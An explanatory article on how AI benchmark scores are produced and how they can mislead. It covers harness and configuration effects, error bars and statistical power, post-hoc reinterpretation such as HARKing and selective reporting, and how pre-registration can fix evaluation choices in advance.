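# Pre-registration and uncertainty reporting in AI benchmark evaluation

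## How a benchmark score is produced and what its error bar means

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks together with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, independent testers and governments use benchmarks to measure what an AI model can do, and the result is usually a single number, such as 70% correct. That number can mislead if whoever runs the test decides what counts as success only after seeing the result, or if the error bar understates the uncertainty. Pre-registration guards against the first problem by creating a dated record of hypotheses, methods and decision rules before the data exist. Uncertainty reporting means stating how much a score could have differed, and why.

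### From prompt to score

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. For example, an item in GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, might be a school arithmetic problem whose correct answer is 18. A program called the harness puts the problem in a prompt with instructions and sometimes a few worked examples, then sends the prompt to an inference engine, the software that runs the model's computations. The engine produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, until the model ends its answer or the output reaches a length limit. An extractor in the harness, often just a pattern-matching rule, then picks out the final answer, and a normalising step makes "$18" and "18.0" count as the same value. A grader compares that value with the answer key and records a 1 if they match and a 0 if they don't. One attempt by a model at one item is called a trial. The harness repeats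 this process for every item, and the score is the average of the ones and zeros.

Some of these steps differ in other benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI gives two examples. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the harness runs software tests on the model's code. In SimpleQA, a second language model extracts and grades the answer. In agentic benchmarks, the model takes many actions before there is anything to grade, and the harness also controls which tools the model has and what information it keeps from one action to the next.

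Everything besides the model and the items that can move the score is the configuration: the harness and its prompt, the engine, the hardware, the length limit and more. People who run "the same benchmark" seldom run the same configuration. When Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, it found four different wordings of the prompt and three different default temperatures. (Temperature sets how much chance enters into the choice of each token.)

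Some of these choices barely affect the score, while others outweigh every other factor. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one small open model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 test items of GSM8K and changed only the length limit. With 8 tokens allowed per answer, the model scored 0.08%, because the engine cut off every answer before it was complete. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%. Readers would recognize 0.08% as a sign of a problem, but they could easily accept the 51.55% it scored with 256 tokens as the result of a mediocre model, even though 59.2% of the answers had hit the limit.

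The extractor can also distort the score after the model has finished. Verma scored one fixed set of GSM8K answers with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave 1,192 correct items, or 90.37%. Taking only a number that followed a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for equals signs and phrases such as "final answer", often picked up intermediate arithmetic and gave 54.59%.

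On a multiple-choice test, the harness can let the model write an answer and then read off the letter, or it can skip the writing and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D. On 1,000 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Verma got between 75.2% and 77.2% from three workable combinations of prompt and scoring method. A fourth gave 21.1%, about what guessing would achieve, because it looked for the answer letter at a position where the prompt format did not reliably put it. Adding a fixed number of points would not correct this error across models, because the gap between writing the answer and the mismatched method was 56 points on that model but only 1.6 points on Mistral-7B.

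Evaluators also have to choose the denominator. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified items in its evaluations of two 2025 models because of problems with the test infrastructure. A model that solved 350 of those 477 would score 73.4% if the evaluator dropped the missing items and 70.0% if the evaluator counted them as failures. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts anything a model did not complete as incorrect.

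### One model, two scores

That same leaderboard provides the clearest recent example of a score that describes a model in a particular configuration. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent gets no instructions and must explore, work out the goal and plan its moves, and people can solve all of the games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 18 November 2026). On the benchmark's standard harness, however, the same model scored 70.3% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

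The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, written in September about the model's predecessor, describes both. Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that earlier work stays usable. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

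Those two headline figures come from different reasoning settings. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort and led with the best result from each harness, which was at "max" for the Standard harness and "high" for the adapter. At "max", the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At "low", it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The effect of the harness thus depends heavily on reasoning effort, and no single figure would describe it correctly.

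In July, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed over which score was the real one for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of retaining the reasoning and compacting old context. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup, free of provider-specific settings, keeps comparisons fair.

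Both are right because they answer different questions. The standard figure shows how models compare through one minimal interface, and the other shows what a model can do with the harness its maker built for it. ARC Prize accepted this in September and now publishes both, labelled. Comparing one kind of figure with the other is misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% can be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, but the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% combines the effects of a better model and a better harness. The choice of figure also affects comparisons between companies. By Faisal's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Google's Gemini 4 Argon by 2.5 points when both use an adapter and by 20.5 points when neither does.

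### Standard error and confidence interval

Besides the choices described so far, chance also affects a score. A different 200 items of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score, and a second trial on the same items might have too. The standard error measures this variation as the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates, over repeated sampling.

For items marked right or wrong, the basic formula takes two steps. Let p be the probability that the model gets a randomly drawn item right. The outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its average squared distance from p, the variance, works out as p(1 − p). Averaging n independent outcomes divides the variance by n, and a square root brings the result back to the scale of the score:

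standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In practice, the evaluator substitutes the observed score for p. For a score of 70% on 200 items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = √0.00105 ≈ 0.032, or about 3.2 percentage points. Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items, 800 in this case.

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If one repeated the whole sampling many times and computed an interval each time, a stated share of those intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true value. For a score well away from 0% and 100%, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 63.6% to 76.4%. An error bar on a chart usually shows this interval, but some charts show one standard error to either side instead, which makes the bar about half as long, so readers need the caption to tell which is shown.

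The formula assumes that the items are independent and drawn at random from a wider population, so the interval describes the model's accuracy on that population (its generalized accuracy), not on the benchmark's fixed list of items. It is also unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. A model that gets all 200 items right would have a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 98.5% would get all 200 right about one time in twenty. The formula also does not fit every metric. An ARC-AGI-3 score, for example, is not a share of items correct. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the metric compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with a human baseline, and that 100% means matching or beating that baseline on every level of every game. Putting 0.703 into the formula would therefore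 produce a number with no clear meaning.

### False positives and power

Most readers want to know whether one score is really higher than another. A false positive is a finding that a difference exists when it does not. The significance level, commonly 5%, is the false positive rate the evaluator accepts when there is no difference. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size.

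Epoch AI tested an open model from OpenAI on GPQA-Diamond, a small benchmark of 198 items, using different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. At that benchmark size, each score has a standard error of about 3 points. If the highest and lowest scores are treated as independent single runs, their variances add, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.2 points. The 95% interval for the six-point difference is then roughly −2 to +14 points. It includes zero, which is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch AI also saw scores vary over about the same range when it kept the implementation fixed.

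A test this small has too little power to show that the prompt makes no difference. Suppose one model's true accuracy is 70% and another's is 75%, and each answers a separate set of 200 items. At the 5% significance level, the evaluator has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the gap. To raise the chance to 80%, each model would need about 1,250 items. Many benchmarks are far smaller than that, and many of the differences developers advertise are smaller than five percentage points.

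### Random error and systematic shift

Random error can raise or lower a score, and it averages out as items or trials are added. Running more trials on the same items reduces only the error from randomness in the model's answers, not the error from which items happened to be included in the benchmark. Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction every time, so averaging does not reduce it.

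Two of Verma's sweeps tested a 1,024-token output limit with the same model, items and engine version. The scores were 93.18% and 93.25%, a difference of one item in 1,319. With a 256-token limit, the score was 51.55%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Testing a hundred times as many items would cut that standard error to 0.14 points, but the result would still be more than 40 points below what the model scores when it has room to finish, because adding items does not correct for answers the limit cuts off.

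Selection can also turn random error into a systematic shift. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They ran one model first, reran every game that scored below 80 with another model, and kept the higher score for each game. They fixed and disclosed this rule, and much of their gain may well come from their harness. But keeping the better of two noisy results raises the average even when the second model is no better than the first. If a model gets an item right half the time, the better of two independent attempts is right three times in four.

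Whether an influence on a score counts as random or systematic depends partly on the claim. If a laboratory always uses the same prompt, the prompt's effect is a constant shift that does not show in the error bars, however often the laboratory repeats the run. But if the claim is about what another competent laboratory would have found, the prompt could differ, and the interval must include that variation. The same applies to the inference engine and the hardware, which can change a model's answers even when its weights and the prompt stay the same.

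Both ways of being misled also arise in the choice of configuration. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the day of the launch. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence on the basis of the 99.9%. A sceptic could have quoted the 62.7% just as accurately. If either side had said beforehand which harness would count and how they would interpret the possible scores, the result could have surprised them. For any benchmark result, it therefore matters whether the evaluators decided what would follow from it before they saw it, and whether the interval around it covers what really varies.

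## How results get reinterpreted after they are seen

Suppose an evaluator expects a new model, B, to beat an older one, A, on a coding benchmark, but the overall scores turn out about equal. The evaluator can still report a success, without any false numbers, by changing the hypothesis, the analysis, the set of runs or the amount of data. These are separate practices, though one project can easily involve all four.

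### Four practices

Suppose one model did better on the database items, and the write-up presents the study as a test of database skills. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, named this "hypothesizing after the results are known" and defined it as presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as though it had come before them. Looking for patterns in results is legitimate when the evaluator labels it as exploratory analysis. Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes the harms that Kerr attributed to the practice, partly because peer review and public data let other people check the new hypothesis. For a benchmark, that check requires new items, because the database items suggested the hypothesis and rerunning the analysis on them cannot provide independent evidence for it.

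An evaluator can change a result by choosing a different analysis, without changing the hypothesis or the model's answers. They can drop timeouts or count them as failures, retry refusals or exclude them, and swap one metric for another. Psychologists call this p-hacking when the aim is a statistically significant result. Changing only the answer-extraction rule moved Verma's GSM8K score by almost 36 points.

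In selective reporting, an evaluator might run B with six prompts and publish only the two results that went well. The published figures are accurate, but readers cannot see the other four results. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting. They suggest a similar survey for machine learning.

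In optional stopping, the evaluator tests for a difference after each batch of items, stops as soon as B is significantly ahead, and otherwise collects more data. This raises the false positive rate even when the hypothesis, analysis and reporting are all sound, because each test is another opportunity for random variation to produce a significant result. With equally spaced tests at the 5% level, the rate is about 14% for five tests and about 19% for ten. With no limit on the number of tests, a false positive is eventually certain. A benchmark's fixed list of items limits the number of tests somewhat, but an evaluator can always add another trial per item.

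### Forking paths without a search

The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that avoiding all four practices is not enough. They write y for the data and φ for all the choices in an analysis, such as what to exclude and which comparison to focus on. If the researcher fixes φ beforehand, the test is T(y; φ). A researcher who goes fishing runs the test under many versions of φ and reports the best result. In a third case, the researcher runs only one test, but the data influenced which one, so the test is T(y; φ(y)). This feels like fixing φ beforehand, but it shares the defect of fishing, because different data would have made another test look like the obvious choice.

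For example, an evaluator might compare two equally good models by looking at the results for short items and long items separately. A difference in either half would have a sensible explanation, so the evaluator tests only the half with the clearer gap, at the 5% level. That test gives a false positive whenever testing either half would have given one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The error rate is almost twice the stated 5%, even though the evaluator ran only one test and acted in good faith.

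Even with a hypothesis chosen in advance, researchers can still decide after seeing the data which results count as support. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published apparent evidence of extrasensory perception. In one experiment, 100 students predicted the positions of erotic images better than chance, but not those of other images. Bem and two colleagues later told critics that the hypothesis about erotic images had come first, from earlier experiments. Gelman and Loken accept this, but point out that worse-than-chance guessing would also have fitted the theory, since arousal might interfere with the ability, and so would a difference between men and women. The hypothesis "B is better at coding" is just as loose, since it could mean that B solves more items, needs fewer attempts, costs less, or does better only on the hard items.

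A significance test is a claim about what would happen with other data, so anyone who relies on one has to consider what tests they would have run on that data. Gelman and Loken admit that it is paradoxical to fault researchers for tests they would have run on data they never saw. They add that multiplicity does little damage when real differences are large and measurement is precise. No plausible amount of forking would produce GPT-6 Astra's 80-point jump between harnesses at low effort, but it could produce a two-point lead on a few hundred items.

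### What selection does to the numbers

When there is no real difference, a single test at the 5% level avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. Twenty independent tests all avoid one with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If an evaluator compares two equally good models in twenty subject areas, testing each at the 5% level, one model will probably win "significantly" in at least one area. This chance is usually lower if the tests overlap, as when several metrics use the same answers. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each area at 0.25% brings the overall chance back to just under 5%. But the correction requires knowing the number of tests, which selective reporting hides and which nobody knows when there are forking paths.

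Selecting the highest-scoring variant of a model also inflates the reported score. Suppose ten variants have the same true accuracy, and each measured score has an independent, roughly normal error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the ten errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the top score is on average about 2.3 points too high (1.54 × 1.5).

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess in points, if the standard error is 1.5 |
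|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 |

An ordinary error bar doesn't account for a score having been selected as the best, so a 95% interval around the best of ten scores contains the true value only about 78% of the time. Variants tested on the same items share the error that comes from the choice of items, and only the error that differs between them inflates the winning score. Retesting the winner on fresh items and reporting only the new result removes this bias.

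### One experiment, 2,430 specifications

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, actually walked the forking paths. The subject was anchoring, the tendency of a number seen beforehand to pull a later estimate towards it. Psychologists have replicated the effect in people many times. Vaccaro tested language models under every combination of

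- nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama),
- three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none),
- three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer,
- three ways of delivering the anchor (as a comparison, embedded in the text, or mentioned incidentally),
- five estimation questions, and
- two rules for outliers (keep or exclude).

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications, and a researcher might reasonably have chosen any one of them as the whole experiment. Five of the six choices change the data the researcher collects, and only the outlier rule is a choice about analysis.

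Vaccaro computed an anchoring index for each specification. Zero means no effect, positive values mean that estimates moved towards the anchor, and negative values mean that they moved away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, but the results ranged from strongly negative, through zero, to above 1.0. By selecting specifications, a researcher could support the claim that language models anchor as people do or that they don't anchor at all. A researcher could also pick one model from each family that fits the preferred claim and report consistent evidence across three architectures, which would look like a robustness check.

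The range shows that the choice of specification can decide the conclusion, but it is weaker evidence of how much of the spread comes from choices that should not matter. Anchoring may really differ between models or questions, and reporting on one model is misleading only if the claim is about models in general. Noise also widens the range. Even if every specification had the same true effect, the highest and lowest of 2,430 independent estimates would lie about 3.5 standard errors from the centre. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

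Vaccaro's larger worry is that another run with an AI agent takes seconds and costs pennies. Experiments on people are also flexible, but their expense discourages researchers from trying everything. Vaccaro considers traditional benchmarks safer because fixed test sets and standard metrics leave researchers fewer choices. That fairly describes a multiple-choice exam run through one standard harness, but it is much less accurate for an agentic benchmark, where the choice of harness matters so much.

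### Frozen predictions, moving rankings

Researchers can still choose how to score predictions after the models have produced them. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) kept systems' predictions fixed and changed only the scoring formula, the version of the answer key, or the decision threshold. They mainly tested relation extraction, in which a system reads a document and lists how the people, places and organisations in it are related. Researchers in this field often report how much better a system does on relations within one sentence than on relations that span sentences, and present a narrower gap as a sign of ability.

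Lu and colleagues compared this gap for two systems, one in the style of a model called ATLOP and one called P3M, on 498 documents. With the original answer key, the ATLOP-style system's gap was larger by 0.0309 (95% interval 0.0167 to 0.0455). They then switched to a revised key, which other researchers had published to restore relations that the first annotators missed. The difference became −0.0053, a drop of 0.0363 (interval 0.0204 to 0.0529), although neither system's predictions had changed. The revised key adds 10,887 relations in these documents, 70.8% of which span sentences. A system that found one of these relations was penalized for a false positive under the old key but gets credit under the new one, and some systems had found many more of them than others.

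The interval that excludes zero is for the change in the difference from one key to the other. Under the revised key, the difference itself has an interval of −0.0190 to +0.0086, which includes zero, so the comparison went from a clear lead to a tie. Lu and colleagues also used their own retrained versions of the systems, because the released ones they tried scored 3.6 to 10 points below their published results.

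In 57 checks on 21 pairs of systems, the ranking reversed 13 times. Three reversals came from the answer key and none from the scoring formula. The other ten came from the decision threshold, the level of confidence at which a candidate relation counts as a prediction. All ten involved the same contrast between a fixed threshold of 0.5 and the system's own threshold. The ATLOP family learns its own threshold, and at 0.5 it loses 47 to 61 points of F1, a score that combines how many predictions are right with how many true relations the system finds. The ten reversals are therefore closer to one repeated finding than to ten separate ones. The finding is still instructive because scoring every system at 0.5 sounds fair and neutral.

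All 13 reversals, including the headline one, are exploratory. The headline reversal survives Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, but that adjusts only for the checks the authors counted. They had registered three other comparisons as confirmatory. Two held up, but the third changed sign between training runs, and they reclassified it as preliminary. Even the confirmatory tier used some data that existed before they froze the plan on 3 October 2026, and they describe it as "confirmatory in discipline rather than prospectively registered".

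The authors then made 147 amendments to the plan, which they logged and released. The only evidence for the freeze date is their own statement. They rebuilt the history of their code repository before release, and amendments 25 to 58 lack the individual digital fingerprints that would reveal later edits. With so many changes, the plan is better evidence of what the authors did, and in what order, than of what they had committed to.

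The log does record failed predictions, so a sceptical reader can weigh them. Lu and colleagues had predicted that the sign of one contrast would agree in fewer than 80% of 15 repetitions with different random seeds, but it agreed in 13, or 87%. They had expected a correlation of at least 0.7 between the effect of a scoring change and the instability of rankings, but got −0.963. They now consider that test uninformative as designed, because it pooled six points from two unlike tasks. Their software located 98.19% of deliberately planted faults, short of the predicted 99%, and an experiment with language models as judges missed one of its registered criteria.

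### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by public vote, has been the subject of a dispute over selective reporting. A user writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, and the Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the Arena, and that only the variants they chose to release got a public score. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

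To see what a company could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlap. The gap is ordinary noise, since each score has a margin of about 21 points and the gap is only 1.1 times the standard error of the difference. But a company that publishes the better of two identical copies still gains about 6 points on average from this noise, by the calculation behind the table above.

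The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect with many variants. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants elsewhere. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores spread. The best-of-k arithmetic supports the objection, because a 100-point gain from 10 variants requires a spread of about 65 points, while a 50-point gain from 20 requires about 27. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the advantage fades as new votes arrive.

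Fresh votes can correct an inflated score, but they do so slowly if the old votes stay in the pool. LMArena said it would mark scores as provisional for releases that followed more than ten parallel tests, until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would cut an 11-point excess only to about 6.6 points.

LMArena also denied any secrecy or favouritism. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants as capacity allowed, and that it had always published results only for publicly available models. That last practice meant that someone reading the leaderboard could not tell whether a score was a model's only result or the best of 27. How much Meta gained is unknown, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' final scores. Both sides have an interest in the dispute,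 since LMArena runs the leaderboard and most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on it.

### When the score really is wrong

An evaluator who saw the 54.59% from Verma's loosest extraction rule would be right to suspect the extractor and fix it. But the same evaluator might never have checked the extractor if the score had been a pleasing 90%. Even a correct repair can therefore be a forking path, because the decision to look for a bug depended on the result.

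Suppose a model solves 700 of 1,000 items, but a faulty grader fails 30 correct answers and passes 30 incorrect ones. The reported score of 70.0% is still right because the errors happen to cancel. If the evaluator then reviews only the failures and fixes every grading error among them, the score rises to 73.0%, which is three percentage points too high even though each correction was valid.

Something similar happened with CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), the benchmark's team described two jumps in Claude Opus 4.5's score. One came from a change of configuration. The model had scored 42% with the team's standard agent software, and the team confirmed a score of 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code after the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported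 far better results with it. The change doesn't help every model, since the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the standard software.

The second jump, from 78% to 95%, came from regrading. The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range calculated from those runs. Where all three runs gave the same number, the range was a single value, and the grader failed answers for tiny rounding differences. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected answers based on valid readings of them. The team reviewed eight affected answers by hand, accepted them all, and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. Kapoor explains that such errors surface late because weak agents rarely get far enough to trigger them.

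The rounding fix is a clear correction because the team had always meant to tolerate small numerical differences and the grader failed to do so. This suggests that a correction is legitimate if a reviewer who knows neither the model nor its score can confirm the error from the item, the answer and the existing rule. A blind reviewer is more useful for deciding whether to accept an alternative reading of an ambiguous task, because that takes more judgement. In a harder case from Anthropic, Opus 4.5 failed a task on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, by finding a better solution than the one the test expected. Giving credit for that may be sensible, but it changes what counts as success, so the new score belongs to a new version of the benchmark.

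A legitimate fix also has to cover every model and every item of the same kind, including answers that passed. Kapoor mentions an agent benchmark that had counted empty responses as successes, an error that a review of failures would not catch. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.5 has both an automatic score of 77.78% and a hand-checked score of 95.5%, while the other models have only automatic scores. Publishing both was good practice, and 77.78% is the one to compare with the other models' scores.

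Anyone who corrects a score after seeing it should disclose the scores before and after, each changed item with the reason, how the error was found, and which other models and passing answers were checked the same way. Readers need the list of changed items to resolve discrepancies like the one in the CORE-Bench results. The percentages imply 45 tasks, of which the model first passed 35. With one task removed, eight more passes would make 43 of 44, or 97.7%, but the two reported failures would make 42 of 44, or 95.5%. Kapoor promised to publish details of the bugs and fixes.

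The team had also prepared a private test set of different papers, to use once an agent passed 80%. The automatic score was just under 80%, and the model qualified for the private test only because regrading raised its score above that threshold. Letting the regrading determine this did little harm, because it only led to a further test on papers that had played no part in the regrading.

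## Pre-registration: what is fixed in advance and whether it binds

A finished report rarely shows which analyses the evaluator planned before seeing the results. Pre-registration lets readers check by comparing the report with a dated plan that the evaluator filed before collecting data. Results that follow the plan are confirmatory, and anything else is either exploratory or a deviation that the evaluator has to explain. The plan binds evaluators only by making departures visible, so how well it binds them depends on how exact it is and on whether anyone compares it with the report.

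### From clinical trials to machine learning

Medicine adopted the practice first. The US register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and by 2019 it held about 300,000 trials from 208 countries (Forde and Paganini, *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, 2019). Vaccaro puts the current total at more than half a million. Psychologists followed after large replication projects failed to reproduce many published results. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported significant results in 36% of its replications of published psychology studies, compared with 97% of the originals, and the effects were about half as large. Two websites, OSF (the Open Science Framework) and AsPredicted, now time-stamp research plans.

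Some journals go further and offer registered reports. Reviewers judge the plan before the data exist, and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they are. Forde and Paganini cite a count of 127 registered reports in biomedicine and psychology, 61% of which reported negative results. The format may not explain the contrast with the 97% positive figure, because the two figures come from different sets of studies and researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt. Selection also complicates the comparisons that Vaccaro cites, in which preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than others, because careful researchers may be more likely to register.

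In machine learning, Forde and Paganini complained of "explorimentation", or poking around to see what happens, and asked researchers to state their hypotheses before collecting data. The NeurIPS conference held workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021, though there the word meant what other fields call registered reports. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues' *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) provides a short pre-registration form for people who train and test predictive models. More recent proposals deal with evaluation itself, including Carro, Burnell and colleagues' *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, and Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents.

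### What a benchmark registration has to fix

A registration is useful only if it settles the choices that could change the result. Vaccaro's template starts with the model and its settings. Researchers give the exact version, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4", and the date of access, because a provider can change the model behind a name. For a model with public weights, they identify the exact weights file and any quantization (storing the weights at reduced precision). They include every prompt in full, because small differences in wording or format can change the answers. They also list the sampling settings, token limits, timeouts and retry limits.

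A pre-registration should specify the rules for exclusions and retries as carefully as the prompt. Suppose a model answers 130 of 200 items correctly, gets 50 wrong and refuses 20. Its score is 65.0% if refusals count as failures and 72.2% if the evaluator drops them. If the evaluator retries them, the score could be as high as 75.0%. All three policies are defensible, so the evaluator has to choose one before seeing how many refusals there are and which model they affect.

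If a language model grades the answers, Vaccaro asks researchers to specify the model's version, its prompt, and a procedure for cases where graders disagree or refuse. Vaccaro also asks them to name one primary metric. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting how widely people will share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would reach ten reposts was right almost 100% of the time, because very few posts reach that number. When the task was to predict the number of reposts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish only the first result.

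The last parts are the statistical test, the decision rule, the stopping rule and the pilot history. The pilot history records how many prompts the researcher tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses. Here is a short registration for an invented comparison of two models on a coding benchmark.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Model B solves a larger share of the benchmark's 500 items than model A. |
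| Models | model-a-2026-03-10 and model-b-2026-11-20, through the maker's public service, 7 to 9 December 2026. |
| Prompt and harness | Prompt version 3 and the harness code, both attached in full. Both models get the same tools. |
| Sampling and limits | Temperature 1.0, at most 32,000 tokens and 30 minutes per trial. |
| Trials per item | Four for each model, 4,000 trials in all. |
| Exclusions and retries | All 500 items stay in. Rerun a trial, at most twice, only if the log shows that the test machine failed before the model began. Refusals, timeouts, cut-off answers and trials that still fail after two reruns count as failures. |
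| Grader | The benchmark's own software tests, version 1.2. |
| Primary metric | For each item, B's share of successful trials minus A's, averaged over the 500 items. |
| Test | 95% interval: the average difference ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the 500 differences ÷ √500). |
| Decision rule | Interval wholly above zero: B is better. Wholly below zero: A is better. Otherwise: inconclusive. |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 4,000 trials. Nobody computes a score before then. |
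| Pilot history | Five prompt wordings, tried with model A on 40 items from outside the benchmark. Version 3 won because the harness could read every answer. Nobody on the team has run model B on coding items. |
| Exploratory analyses | Scores by subject area, and cost per solved item. |

If neither model comes out ahead, the evaluator can still report that B did better on database items, but only as an exploratory result. If the evaluator drops timeouts or adds a fifth trial per item to put B ahead, any reader could see that this departs from the plan. The plan tests only whether the two models differ at all. Setting a score that a model must reach takes more thought, because the evaluator has to decide how large a difference matters.

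An evaluator can also pre-register a test of whether a result holds across prompts or models. Vaccaro accepts this if the researcher lists every variant beforehand and reports every one afterwards. A result that holds on three models named in advance is better evidence than one that holds on three models picked from six after the results were known.

### Pilots and staged designs

Few people can write such a plan without trying the software first, and the published protocols differ on whether to register before or after this pilot. PREP-Eval has six phases: goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, data analysis, and conclusions and review. The team registers at the end of the third phase, runs its pilots in the fourth, and documents any resulting changes. In Vaccaro's template, the researcher runs the pilots before registering and discloses them. Registering before the pilot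 lets readers see what the pilot changed, while registering afterward makes the plan less likely to need changes during the full run. A team can get both advantages by registering before the pilot and filing a second dated version between the pilot and the full run.

Carro and colleagues also let a team explore the full data at the start of the fifth phase and then adjust its analysis plan. The team explains the deviation in its final report, so nobody is misled, but the adjusted analysis is no longer confirmatory.

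Hofman and colleagues divide their form into two parts for a similar reason. Researchers complete the first part, which covers the problem, the data and the metric, before training any model. They complete the second part, which covers the finished model and has space for changes to the first part, before touching the test data.

In a staged design, the researcher goes further and writes rules for the changes in advance. In Vaccaro's example, if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context to the prompts, and if it is above 90%, switches to harder items from a backup set. These rules adjust the difficulty of the test without referring to the hypothesis. However, a rule such as "add 200 items if the difference is not yet significant" is optional stopping, which inflates the false positive rate even when it is written down in advance, unless the plan also sets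 a stricter significance level.

### Open code, held-out items and hashes

Machine learning has its own safeguards, but none of them replaces registration. Open code lets other people reproduce a published analysis, but it doesn't show how many other analyses the researchers ran first.

A held-out test set is a group of items that developers do not use for training or tuning. A sequestered set is stricter because someone other than the developers keeps the items or the answers. Both protect against tuning a model to the test, but a held-out set is no longer held out if its owner reuses it. Even with a secret test set, an evaluator can still choose the metric, the refusal policy or the comparison after seeing the scores.

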